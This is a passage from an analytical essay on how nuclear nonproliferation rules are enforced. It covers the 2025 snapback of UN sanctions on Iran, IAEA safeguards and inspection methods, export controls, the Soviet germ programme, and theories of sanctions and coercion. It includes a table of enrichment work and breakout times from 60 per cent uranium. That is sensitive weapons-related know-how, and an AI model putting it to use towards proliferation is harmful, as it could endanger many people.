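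Britain, France and Germany used the snapback clause on 28 August 2025 (DiCarlo, *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-proliferation*, 2025). On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, while nine voted against (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*). A week later, the day before the sanctions were due to return, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay. Only Algeria and Pakistan joined them (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*). Western members opposed the delay because it demanded nothing of Iran (Security Council Report, 2025).

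Russia, China and Iran maintain that the UN sanctions on Iran never came back into force. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025), they argue that Britain, France and Germany had stopped keeping their side of the 2015 nuclear deal. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) adds that the Europeans bypassed a 35-day dispute procedure. Iran's Foreign Ministry cites the divided votes of September 2025 as proof that the Security Council did not agree that the European notice to restore sanctions was valid.

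The argument based on the divided votes is weak, because the drafters designed the snapback clause to work without agreement. The complaint about procedure is more serious, although the Europeans had opened the dispute procedure against Iran in January 2020. Council members had also rejected a notice before. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, nearly all of them, including Britain and France, replied that the United States no longer had the right.

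Russia and China also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's business with Iran's programme. In September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. The vote was eleven to two in favour, with two abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the United States would set up its own monitoring panel with other countries, but according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, he did not say how it would work.

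The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Waltz also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If the accusation is true, Russia broke an arms embargo only if the sanctions are in force. The two sides disagree about whether they are, so even perfect monitoring could not settle whether Russia committed a violation.

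A court ruling might settle the legal disagreement, but probably not for Russia and China. Both voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Since then, the Quincy Institute reports, Russia has come to rely on Iranian arms for its war in Ukraine, and China's imports of Iranian oil have more than doubled. The two countries' legal objections may be sincere, but they also suit their interests very well. They also have a grievance. In the General Assembly debate on the veto, China's delegate blamed the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

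### The referral of September 2026

Even if Resolution 2231 had expired, the IAEA's Board could still report Iran to the Security Council under the agency's own statute. It did so in September 2026, through a resolution from Britain, France, Germany and the United States that only Russia, China and Niger opposed. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the resolution built on the June 2025 finding about uranium traces and a June 2026 demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Russia, China and Iran replied in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

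The UN Security Council was able to discuss Iran on 27 October because no member can veto a vote on the agenda. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that eleven members voted to hold the discussion, Russia and China voted against it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for access to its nuclear material, including its highly enriched uranium. Russia or China could still have vetoed any new sanctions.

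Three weeks later Iran had still not given inspectors the access they wanted, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but it had not shown this either. Russia and China blame the attackers for the fact that inspectors are shut out of the bombed sites. In a joint statement that the Lebanese channel Al-Manar published as *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, they and Iran demanded an end to attacks and credible assurances against new ones before inspections fully resume.

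Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board voted for the 2025 finding, which makes their position easier to defend. Unlike the weapons alleged in Iraq, the uranium traces were real. But a government that expects a finding of guilt to lead to air strikes has a reason to vote against the finding, whatever it thinks of the evidence.

### Acting without agreement

A strong state can enforce a ban despite disagreement if it has the means and needs little help from others. This is most true of military attacks. The United States did not need the Council's votes to invade Iraq, and neither it nor Israel needed them to bomb Iran. American financial sanctions also work fairly well without agreement, because foreign banks that deal with Iran risk losing access to dollars. Inspections and trade embargoes need much more cooperation, because the target has to admit inspectors and its trading partners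 have to honour the embargo. Three European governments used the snapback to formally restore sanctions against the wishes of Russia and China, but they could not make those two countries apply them.

Acting alone also makes it harder to get help. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. Other countries had paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised, but the United States paid for most of the 2003 invasion. This comparison exaggerates the value of the Council's approval, because Iraq had occupied Kuwait in 1990 and rich neighbours feared they might be next. In 2016 Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war, led by John Chilcot, concluded that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by going to war without the support of a majority of its members.

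A state that uses force despite international disapproval does not always suffer much for it, particularly if it has a powerful ally. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Even the United States, Israel's ally, voted in favour, but the Council imposed no sanctions.

A state that acts alone also decides for itself whether its accusation is true. In 2003 the governments that refused to authorise the invasion of Iraq turned out to be right to want more inspections, although several of them had suspected Iraq too. But they would have been just as cautious if Iraq had been hiding a bomb programme, and the delay might then have given Saddam time to finish it.

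## Drawing the line and detecting violations

Blix wanted a few more months to inspect Iraq in 2003. Whether governments can safely wait that long depends on how close a suspected state could get to a bomb in the meantime, which depends partly on what the rule forbids. If the rule forbids early steps in the long industrial process of making a bomb, inspectors may discover a violation while there is still time to respond, but they will usually be too late if it forbids only a finished weapon.

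### Why the line is at nuclear material

The NPT forbids most states to manufacture nuclear weapons but does not define "manufacture". In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told senators that his government took the word to include building a prototype bomb or making parts useful only in a bomb. Under this interpretation, a state could enrich uranium or stockpile nuclear material for a peaceful programme as long as the IAEA could apply safeguards. Inspectors therefore mostly try to establish whether declared material is still where it should be, and whether a state has any that it did not declare.

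A ban on knowing how to build a bomb would be nearly impossible to enforce. The US government published a general account of its wartime project in August 1945. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design within about three years. Inspectors cannot count or contain knowledge, and engineers who build power reactors need much of the same physics.

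Finished bombs are easier to define but much harder to detect. Eight kilograms of plutonium would make a ball about nine centimetres across, and a state could keep the weapon in any guarded building.

Nuclear material is easier to control because making it takes industrial plants and inspectors can measure it. The drawback is that a state can do most of the work towards a bomb without breaking the treaty.

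### Accounts, seals, cameras and dust

The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets a deadline for noticing that this much is missing, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection deadline |
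|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The quantities are rough, and a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The deadlines are goals that inspectors cannot meet if a country refuses to let them in.

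Inspection begins with a state declaring its nuclear material and facilities, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They also check each plant against its design drawings, in case the operator has altered it, then go through the operator's books and measure a sample of the items listed there. Between visits they rely on cameras, radiation monitors and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with equipment, according to Georgia Tech. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to measure its contents again.

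Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect uranium and plutonium dust, which is very hard to clean up completely. A laboratory can tell from a single particle how far someone had enriched the uranium. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation, so it probably had more plutonium than it had admitted. It refused to let inspectors into two waste sites that might have settled the matter. In March 1993 it announced its first withdrawal from the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal three months later.

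Bookkeeping is less reliable where plants handle material in bulk. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not rule out a loss of that size, but cameras and monitors reduce the problem because a thief would have to get the plutonium past them.

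### How little work remains at 60 per cent

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The standard formula assigns uranium a value per kilogram that depends on the fraction x that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The work a plant does equals the value of the product and waste minus the value of the uranium fed in, with each value multiplied by the mass of the material. A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its final waste needs about 5,360 units of work to make one significant quantity at 90 per cent enrichment, which is about 28 kilograms of uranium.

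The table divides that work by stage, assuming that the later stages return their waste as feed once its enrichment has fallen to the natural level. The last column is for a hypothetical plant that does 5,000 units of work a year, which takes about 1,000 centrifuges at five units each.

| Enrichment reached | Work done | Work left to reach 90% | Share done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 0 | 5,360 | 0% | 13 months |
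| 3.67% | 3,900 | 1,460 | 73% | 106 days |
| 5% | 4,160 | 1,200 | 78% | 87 days |
| 20% | 4,930 | 430 | 92% | 32 days |
| 60% | 5,250 | 110 | 98% | 8 days |

The early stages of enrichment take so much work because most of the unwanted atoms are removed then. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 20 per cent, a plant has to remove about 965 of the other 993. It then has to remove only about 23 more to reach 60 per cent, and another four to reach 90 per cent.

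The IAEA should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). A state that diverted 60 per cent uranium just after a visit could have enough for a bomb more than three weeks before the next visit. Each bomb would need about 42 kilograms of this uranium, so Iran's unverified stockpile of roughly 440 kilograms would be enough for about ten, the same figure the IAEA's director general has given.

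A state with enough enriched uranium for a bomb would still have to turn it from gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon, which could take months or longer. But inspectors would be much less likely to find that work, because the state could do it in small workshops. Limits on enrichment and stockpiles, such as those Iran accepted in 2015, therefore give other governments warning time that more frequent inspections could not fully replace.

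### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared. Its inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in buildings the inspectors did not visit, including some at Tuwaitha.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 they photographed a convoy of trucks carrying large equipment away from a military base, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with powerful magnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for bombs during the Second World War, then stopped using them for that purpose because they were inefficient. Western intelligence agencies had largely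 overlooked the possibility that Iraq would revive the method.

The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections of undeclared places, but it had hardly ever done so, and it had little information about where to look. In 1997 its Board approved stronger rules, the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol also has to declare its uranium mines, its workshops for centrifuge parts, its exports of nuclear equipment and its fuel research, even if that research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, generally on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They still cannot search a country at will, as they could in Iraq after its defeat.

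States choose whether to accept the protocol. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Iran followed it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021 (IAEA, 2025).

If a state has accepted the protocol and inspectors find nothing suspicious, the IAEA may eventually conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For most other states, it can conclude this only about the material they have declared. In 2022 the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 74 states.

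Evidence of hidden nuclear work can take many years to become a formal finding. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The Board based its finding that June on unexplained uranium traces from these sites. Environmental samples can expose work from two decades earlier, which should worry a government thinking of cheating, but a finding that comes twenty years late gives other states no chance to stop the work.

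The agency now tries to focus its inspections on the quickest routes to a bomb and the more sensitive materials. For each of 45 states with the protocol, its analysts have mapped the possible routes and estimated how long each would take, using a model of a hidden plant with standard processing times. They class a route of two years or less as near term and one of five years or more as long term. This seems a sensible way to use a small staff, but it covers only the routes analysts think of, and before 1991 few would have expected Iraq to use calutrons.

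### What suppliers will not sell

Iraq had bought much of its equipment from Western companies, often as ordinary industrial goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already had a list of items made specially for nuclear use, including reactors, centrifuges and plants for separating plutonium. In 1992 it added a second list for goods that also have other uses. The second list includes high-strength steel, carbon fibre, precise machine tools and some vacuum pumps, when they meet the standard a weapons programme would need.

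Members agree not to sell goods on the second list if there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer will use them for a bomb. When a member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who are not supposed to make the same sale without consulting it. The guidelines are not a treaty, so each member has to put them into its own law and check its own exporters.

Export controls can also help detect weapons programmes. A company that orders special steel and frequency converters, and gives an odd explanation of their use, may reveal a programme before there is any uranium to measure. But many legitimate companies buy the same goods. A determined state can also make some of these goods at home or buy them from countries outside the group, so the controls probably delay more programmes than they stop.

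### Staff and money

The IAEA spent little on safeguards in 2022, given what states expect safeguards to do. Its safeguards department had a regular budget of €152 million, €26 million in voluntary contributions, and 858 staff. Only about 275 of them are inspectors who travel regularly, according to the IAEA's magazine, while more than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under safeguards. In 2018, the IAEA had 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards and a regular safeguards budget of €138.6 million, or about €650 for each potential bomb. Most of that material was in spent fuel, which is cheap to monitor because it is heavy, radioactive and seldom moved.

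According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, and the agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2022, inspectors carried out about as many verifications, but the agency bought 1,795 images. Satellite images can show a new building or a tunnel entrance, but not whether anyone inside is enriching uranium.

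The agency also depends on a few members paying on time. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of its budget and have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' opinion article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the director general warned that without significant payments soon, the IAEA could not meet its legal obligations. Late payments especially threaten inspections because the regular budget pays for them, as the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains, while donors pay for much of the new technology. A large contributor can therefore weaken inspections everywhere by paying late, even if it never votes against one.

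### Why nuclear technology is easier to inspect than most

States have managed to verify a ban on nuclear weapons even though the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why, using two properties of a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look closely. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, close inspection also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

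Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but nuclear technology has few uses, so someone who inspects an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors sent by the IAEA would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

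Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so the data set has 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements in both. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
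| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in 3, mostly narrow or closely inspected. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. One agreement, on biological weapons. |

Missiles are a good test because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American analysts could tell which was which from a distance, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

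Anti-satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the late 1970s armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. Bad relations alone cannot explain the failure, because the two governments signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while the first round was stalling. The United States also wanted to protect its Space Shuttle, which Soviet negotiators kept trying to include in the ban, but that dispute was partly about whether a civilian spacecraft was a weapon.

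The totals are weaker evidence. Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies and interpreted the negotiations themselves, and two of the four groups have fewer than six cases. One of the five cases that are both widely used and hard to tell apart is motor vehicles, which nobody tried very hard to ban. Vaynman and Volpe do guard against one bias by leaving out components such as semiconductors, which a limit on AI would have to track. States have had little reason to restrict these components for arms control, so including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

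Their account of nuclear inspections also fits West Germany better than Iran, whose nuclear sites are themselves the likely targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

### The hidden Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. The United States could accept this fairly easily because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon's advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

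The Soviet Union signed too, and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place under a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which also made real medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but several independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The question stayed open until the 1990s, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the likely day of the leak.

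Other governments learned how large the programme was mainly from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the Soviet Union was making weapons, but their hosts gave defensive or medical explanations for what the visitors saw. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

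The IAEA's methods would have been of limited use against biological weapons. Nuclear accounting relies on a chokepoint in the supply of material, but a weapons programme can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so there is no equivalent of a significant quantity to count. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its operators can sterilise it before inspectors arrive.

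From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add required declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of drug companies and American biodefence programmes. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts both objections. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general, so a different government might have accepted the draft.

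Regular visits could have made the Soviet biological weapons programme harder to hide. Some of its plants were far too large for their stated purpose, and the Soviets tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. But inspectors would have had to argue about what a building was for, whereas in North Korea in 1992 they could compare plutonium samples with the government's declaration.

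## Sanctions, threats and promises

When inspectors or spies find signs of a weapons programme, other governments usually try pressure before they consider an attack. They can cut off aid and trade, withhold reactor fuel or threaten to end an alliance. The results look poor. The political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases of American sanctions against a weapons programme already under way, and they worked in only three. But this count, discussed in a review forum on his book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), leaves out governments that never started a programme because they feared sanctions.

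### The programmes that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions works mainly by deterring governments from starting a weapons programme. A government that depends on the United States, and expects to lose American support if it seeks a bomb, does not seek one. Those that try anyway have little to lose or want the bomb very badly, so sanctions against them usually fail. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the forum, compares this to judging whether speeding fines work, which requires looking at the drivers who kept to the limit as well as those who got tickets.

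Suppose 100 governments are tempted to build a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 90 of them, and actual sanctions stop two of the other ten. An observer who counts only the ten programmes sees a success rate of 20 per cent, although the policy has stopped 92 of the 100 governments.

| Invented case | Deterred | Start a programme | Stopped by sanctions | Visible success rate | Programmes prevented |
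|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempted, threat believed | 90 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 92 |
| 100 tempted, threat doubted | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 70 |
| Only 10 tempted | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 |

If governments doubt the threat, more of them start programmes, including many that sanctions can hurt. The visible success rate is then higher, but the policy prevents fewer programmes. The record in the last row would look exactly the same if 90 of the governments had never wanted a bomb, so a low success rate is consistent with Miller's argument but is not evidence for it.

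Starting in 1976, Congress passed laws that cut off most aid to countries importing certain equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, which made the threat of American sanctions much more credible. If the threat matters, dependence on the United States should do more to deter governments from seeking nuclear weapons after these laws than before them. Miller tested this using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own data set of American sanctions. He measured dependence by factors such as trade, aid and the presence of American troops.

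Nicholas Miller found, as he expected, that only inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States have pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after that, according to Brown University's 2014 profile, *Nicholas Miller*.

The NPT and shared export controls also took effect in the 1970s, so they could help explain the change. Fuhrmann notes that Miller's comparison may partly reflect the treaty's effect, and that the periods overlap too much to separate the two. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He adds that export controls applied to everyone, but the countries that stopped starting programmes were those firmly aligned with the United States.

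The second reply is stronger, but aligned countries also had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb. Julia Macdonald notes that Miller has little evidence from inside the governments that supposedly feared sanctions. Jayita Sarkar, a historian, doubts they had much to fear. The Carter administration waived its own rules to keep reactor fuel flowing to India, and it said nothing publicly about a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean in 1979. Miller has probably shown that the threat of sanctions prevented some programmes, but nobody can say whether the number is closer to the first row of the table or the last.

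### Pressure on allies

Sanctions can still stop a programme that has begun if its government didn't expect them or underestimated how much they would hurt. Miller explains South Korea and Taiwan this way, since both started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws. In both cases the United States could also threaten to withdraw its military protection.

The United States had made the same kind of threat to West Germany. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, but his government later held secret talks with France and Italy about developing them jointly. When Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with France in 1963, American officials warned Bonn that it could not take the presence of American troops for granted. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) studied West German policy from 1954 to 1969 and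 concluded that a security guarantee may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave.

West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 under a new chancellor, Willy Brandt, who already favoured the treaty, so American threats don't fully explain the signature. In a review of the book *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, Davenport (2025) describes a chapter in which Dogukan Cansin Karakus credits a mixture of penalties and rewards.

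The United States helped to prompt South Korea's secret nuclear weapons programme by withdrawing about 20,000 troops in 1971. President Park Chung Hee began the programme soon afterwards. In 1975 American officials warned his government that buying a French plutonium plant would endanger loans for a power reactor and the wider relationship between the two countries. South Korea, which still had tens of thousands of American troops to lose, cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

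Taiwan gave in to American pressure twice. It stopped work on separating plutonium in the late 1970s but secretly resumed about ten years later. In January 1988 the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, who had been spying for the CIA, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan close its research reactor permanently. By that time Taiwan got around half of its electricity from nuclear power stations that ran on American fuel. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that this kind of dependence makes countries with civilian reactors more vulnerable to sanctions, which partly offsets the help the reactors give to a weapons programme.

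Dependence gives a protector leverage only while the ally expects protection to continue. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the earlier American threats but continued its nuclear program because it feared that the United States would abandon it anyway. That fear was reasonable, since Washington broke off formal relations in 1979. Korda (2018) found that protectors who rely only on guarantees, or only on threats, are likely to encourage an ally to keep its nuclear options open.

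### When complying does not help

Reid Pauly, another political scientist, thinks this fear explains many failures of coercion. On the podcast Trending Globally, he says that American threats work only about a third of the time. Targets often believe the threat but expect punishment even if they give in. Steps that make a threat more believable can also make the promise not to carry it out less believable. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book *The Art of Coercion*.

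A simple formula captures the argument. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if a government defies a demand, *q* the chance of punishment if it complies, *C* the cost of the punishment and *V* the value of the weapons programme. Defying is worth *V* − *pC*, and complying is worth −*qC*. The government therefore complies if

(*p* − *q*)*C* > *V*.

| Invented case | Chance if it defies | Chance if it complies | Cost | Incentive to comply |
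|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable promise | 80% | 10% | 10 | 7 |
| Doubtful promise | 80% | 60% | 10 | 2 |
| Doubtful promise, harsher punishment | 80% | 60% | 20 | 4 |
| Near-certain punishment either way | 95% | 90% | 20 | 1 |

A government that values its programme at 3 would give it up in the first and third cases but not in the others. In the last case it faces the harshest and most certain punishment, yet has the least reason to comply. The laws that made American sanctions credible in the 1970s could have this drawback, because a president who cannot easily avoid imposing sanctions may also find it hard to lift them.

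In the formula, the loss from punishment is the same whether or not the government complies. But a state that has disarmed may lose more if attacked. Suppose it would lose 15 instead of 10 and the promise is doubtful, as in the second row. Its expected loss is then 9 if it complies and 8 if it defies, so it should defy even if the programme has no other value to it.

Pauly gives three reasons why a government may expect to be punished even if it complies. The coercer may have tied the same sanctions to several demands, so meeting one brings no relief. An ally or a domestic rival of the coercer may want to punish the target whatever it does. The target may also have to admit to secret work, which could provoke further demands. A coercer can reduce these fears by tying each punishment to a separate demand, restraining its partners and showing the target how much it already knows.

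### South Africa and Libya

South Africa refused to sign the NPT in the 1970s and 1980s partly because its leaders did not expect signing to bring relief from sanctions. Other countries were also imposing sanctions over apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, and would have kept those in place whether or not it gave up the bomb. In the formula, *q* was close to *p*.

President F. W. de Klerk decided to scrap the bombs soon after he took office in 1989. He was also starting to dismantle apartheid, so South Africa could now hope that sanctions would end. But the bombs were also becoming less useful, because Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was ending. The case is therefore better evidence of why coercion failed earlier than of why South Africa disarmed. Sources also disagree about whether the sanctions succeeded. Bekaj's *Sanctions alone may not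 stop nuclear proliferation* lists South Africa and Libya as the only countries under major nuclear sanctions that gave up their programmes voluntarily, but Miller counts the sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 as a failure.

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the two countries were about to invade Iraq. The invasion made their threats credible, but Qaddafi suspected that they would attack even if he disarmed. According to Pauly, Britain and the United States spent months overcoming this suspicion. They kept officials who wanted a harder line out of the talks, and they showed Libya what they had learned about its purchases from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so Libya knew that confessing would reveal little new. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical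 weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year.

In 2011, as Qaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, NATO began an air campaign to protect civilians. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October. NATO did not attack over nuclear weapons, but a government deciding whether to disarm has to consider attacks for any reason. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare for an invasion. Even if Libya had kept its nuclear programme, it might not have had a working bomb by 2011, because much of its enrichment equipment was still in crates when it gave the programme up.

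### North Korea, 1994 to 2006

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States promised to arrange the construction of two power reactors, supply fuel oil in the meantime and move towards normal relations. This deal, the Agreed Framework, kept the plutonium programme frozen for eight years.

Both sides broke promises. The Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing. Oil shipments often arrived late, and the United States did not ease its main trade sanctions until 2000. The deal had aimed to complete one of the reactors by 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. North Korea had meanwhile started a secret enrichment programme. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary by Miller, stresses that it did so after the United States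 had delayed the promised benefits.

The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. The United States and its partners stopped supplying oil, and North Korea expelled inspectors and left the NPT. In September 2005 it promised in a joint statement to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. But a few days earlier the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

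This sequence fits Pauly's theory well. One part of the American government was offering relief while another was applying new pressure over a different issue. But North Korea may have wanted a bomb so much that no promise would have been enough, and its trade with China limited the harm American sanctions could do. The eight-year freeze is the best evidence that promises had some effect.

### The 2015 deal with Iran

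Iran had more to gain from an agreement. By 2013 American and European sanctions had roughly halved its oil exports. The July 2015 deal required Iran to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and limited its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15 years. In return, the other powers lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

Pauly thinks the deal was possible because the Obama administration separated the nuclear issue from disputes about missiles and foreign policy. Congress also limited its own power to obstruct sanctions relief, and Israel decided not to attack at that time. Iran agreed to the deal four years after Qaddafi's death, so one broken promise evidently does not make all later ones worthless.

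Davenport notes that lifting sanctions did not by itself bring Iran the economic benefits it had hoped for. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. His Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, then listed twelve demands, including an end to enrichment, missile development and support for armed groups across the Middle East. The demands combined issues that Obama had separated.

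Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The withdrawal showed Iran that complying would not keep American sanctions away, though critics of the deal had reason to dislike limits that would expire. The return of UN sanctions in 2025, after air strikes that June, made any new promise even harder to believe.

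Bell argues that American promises were credible in the past largely because both parties supported nonproliferation policy. In his 2019 commentary, Miller suggests restoring some of that support by giving Congress a chance to vote against each deal. But Congress had this chance with the Iran deal in 2015. Opponents failed to block the deal, and a president from their party abandoned it three years later.

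### Do rewards work better?

Rewards depend on assurance too. Suppose a government values a power reactor at 5 and has a 90 per cent chance of getting one if it complies and a 10 per cent chance if it defies. The offer adds 4 to its incentive to comply. If the threat of punishment already gives it an incentive of 4, the offer adds as much as doubling the punishment would. If the reactor will probably never arrive, or will arrive whatever the government does, the offer adds almost nothing. In the forum, Andrew Coe makes this point about France and Pakistan, which expected American help even if they continued their programmes. Miller agrees that rewards can be useful and says they mattered in Iran.

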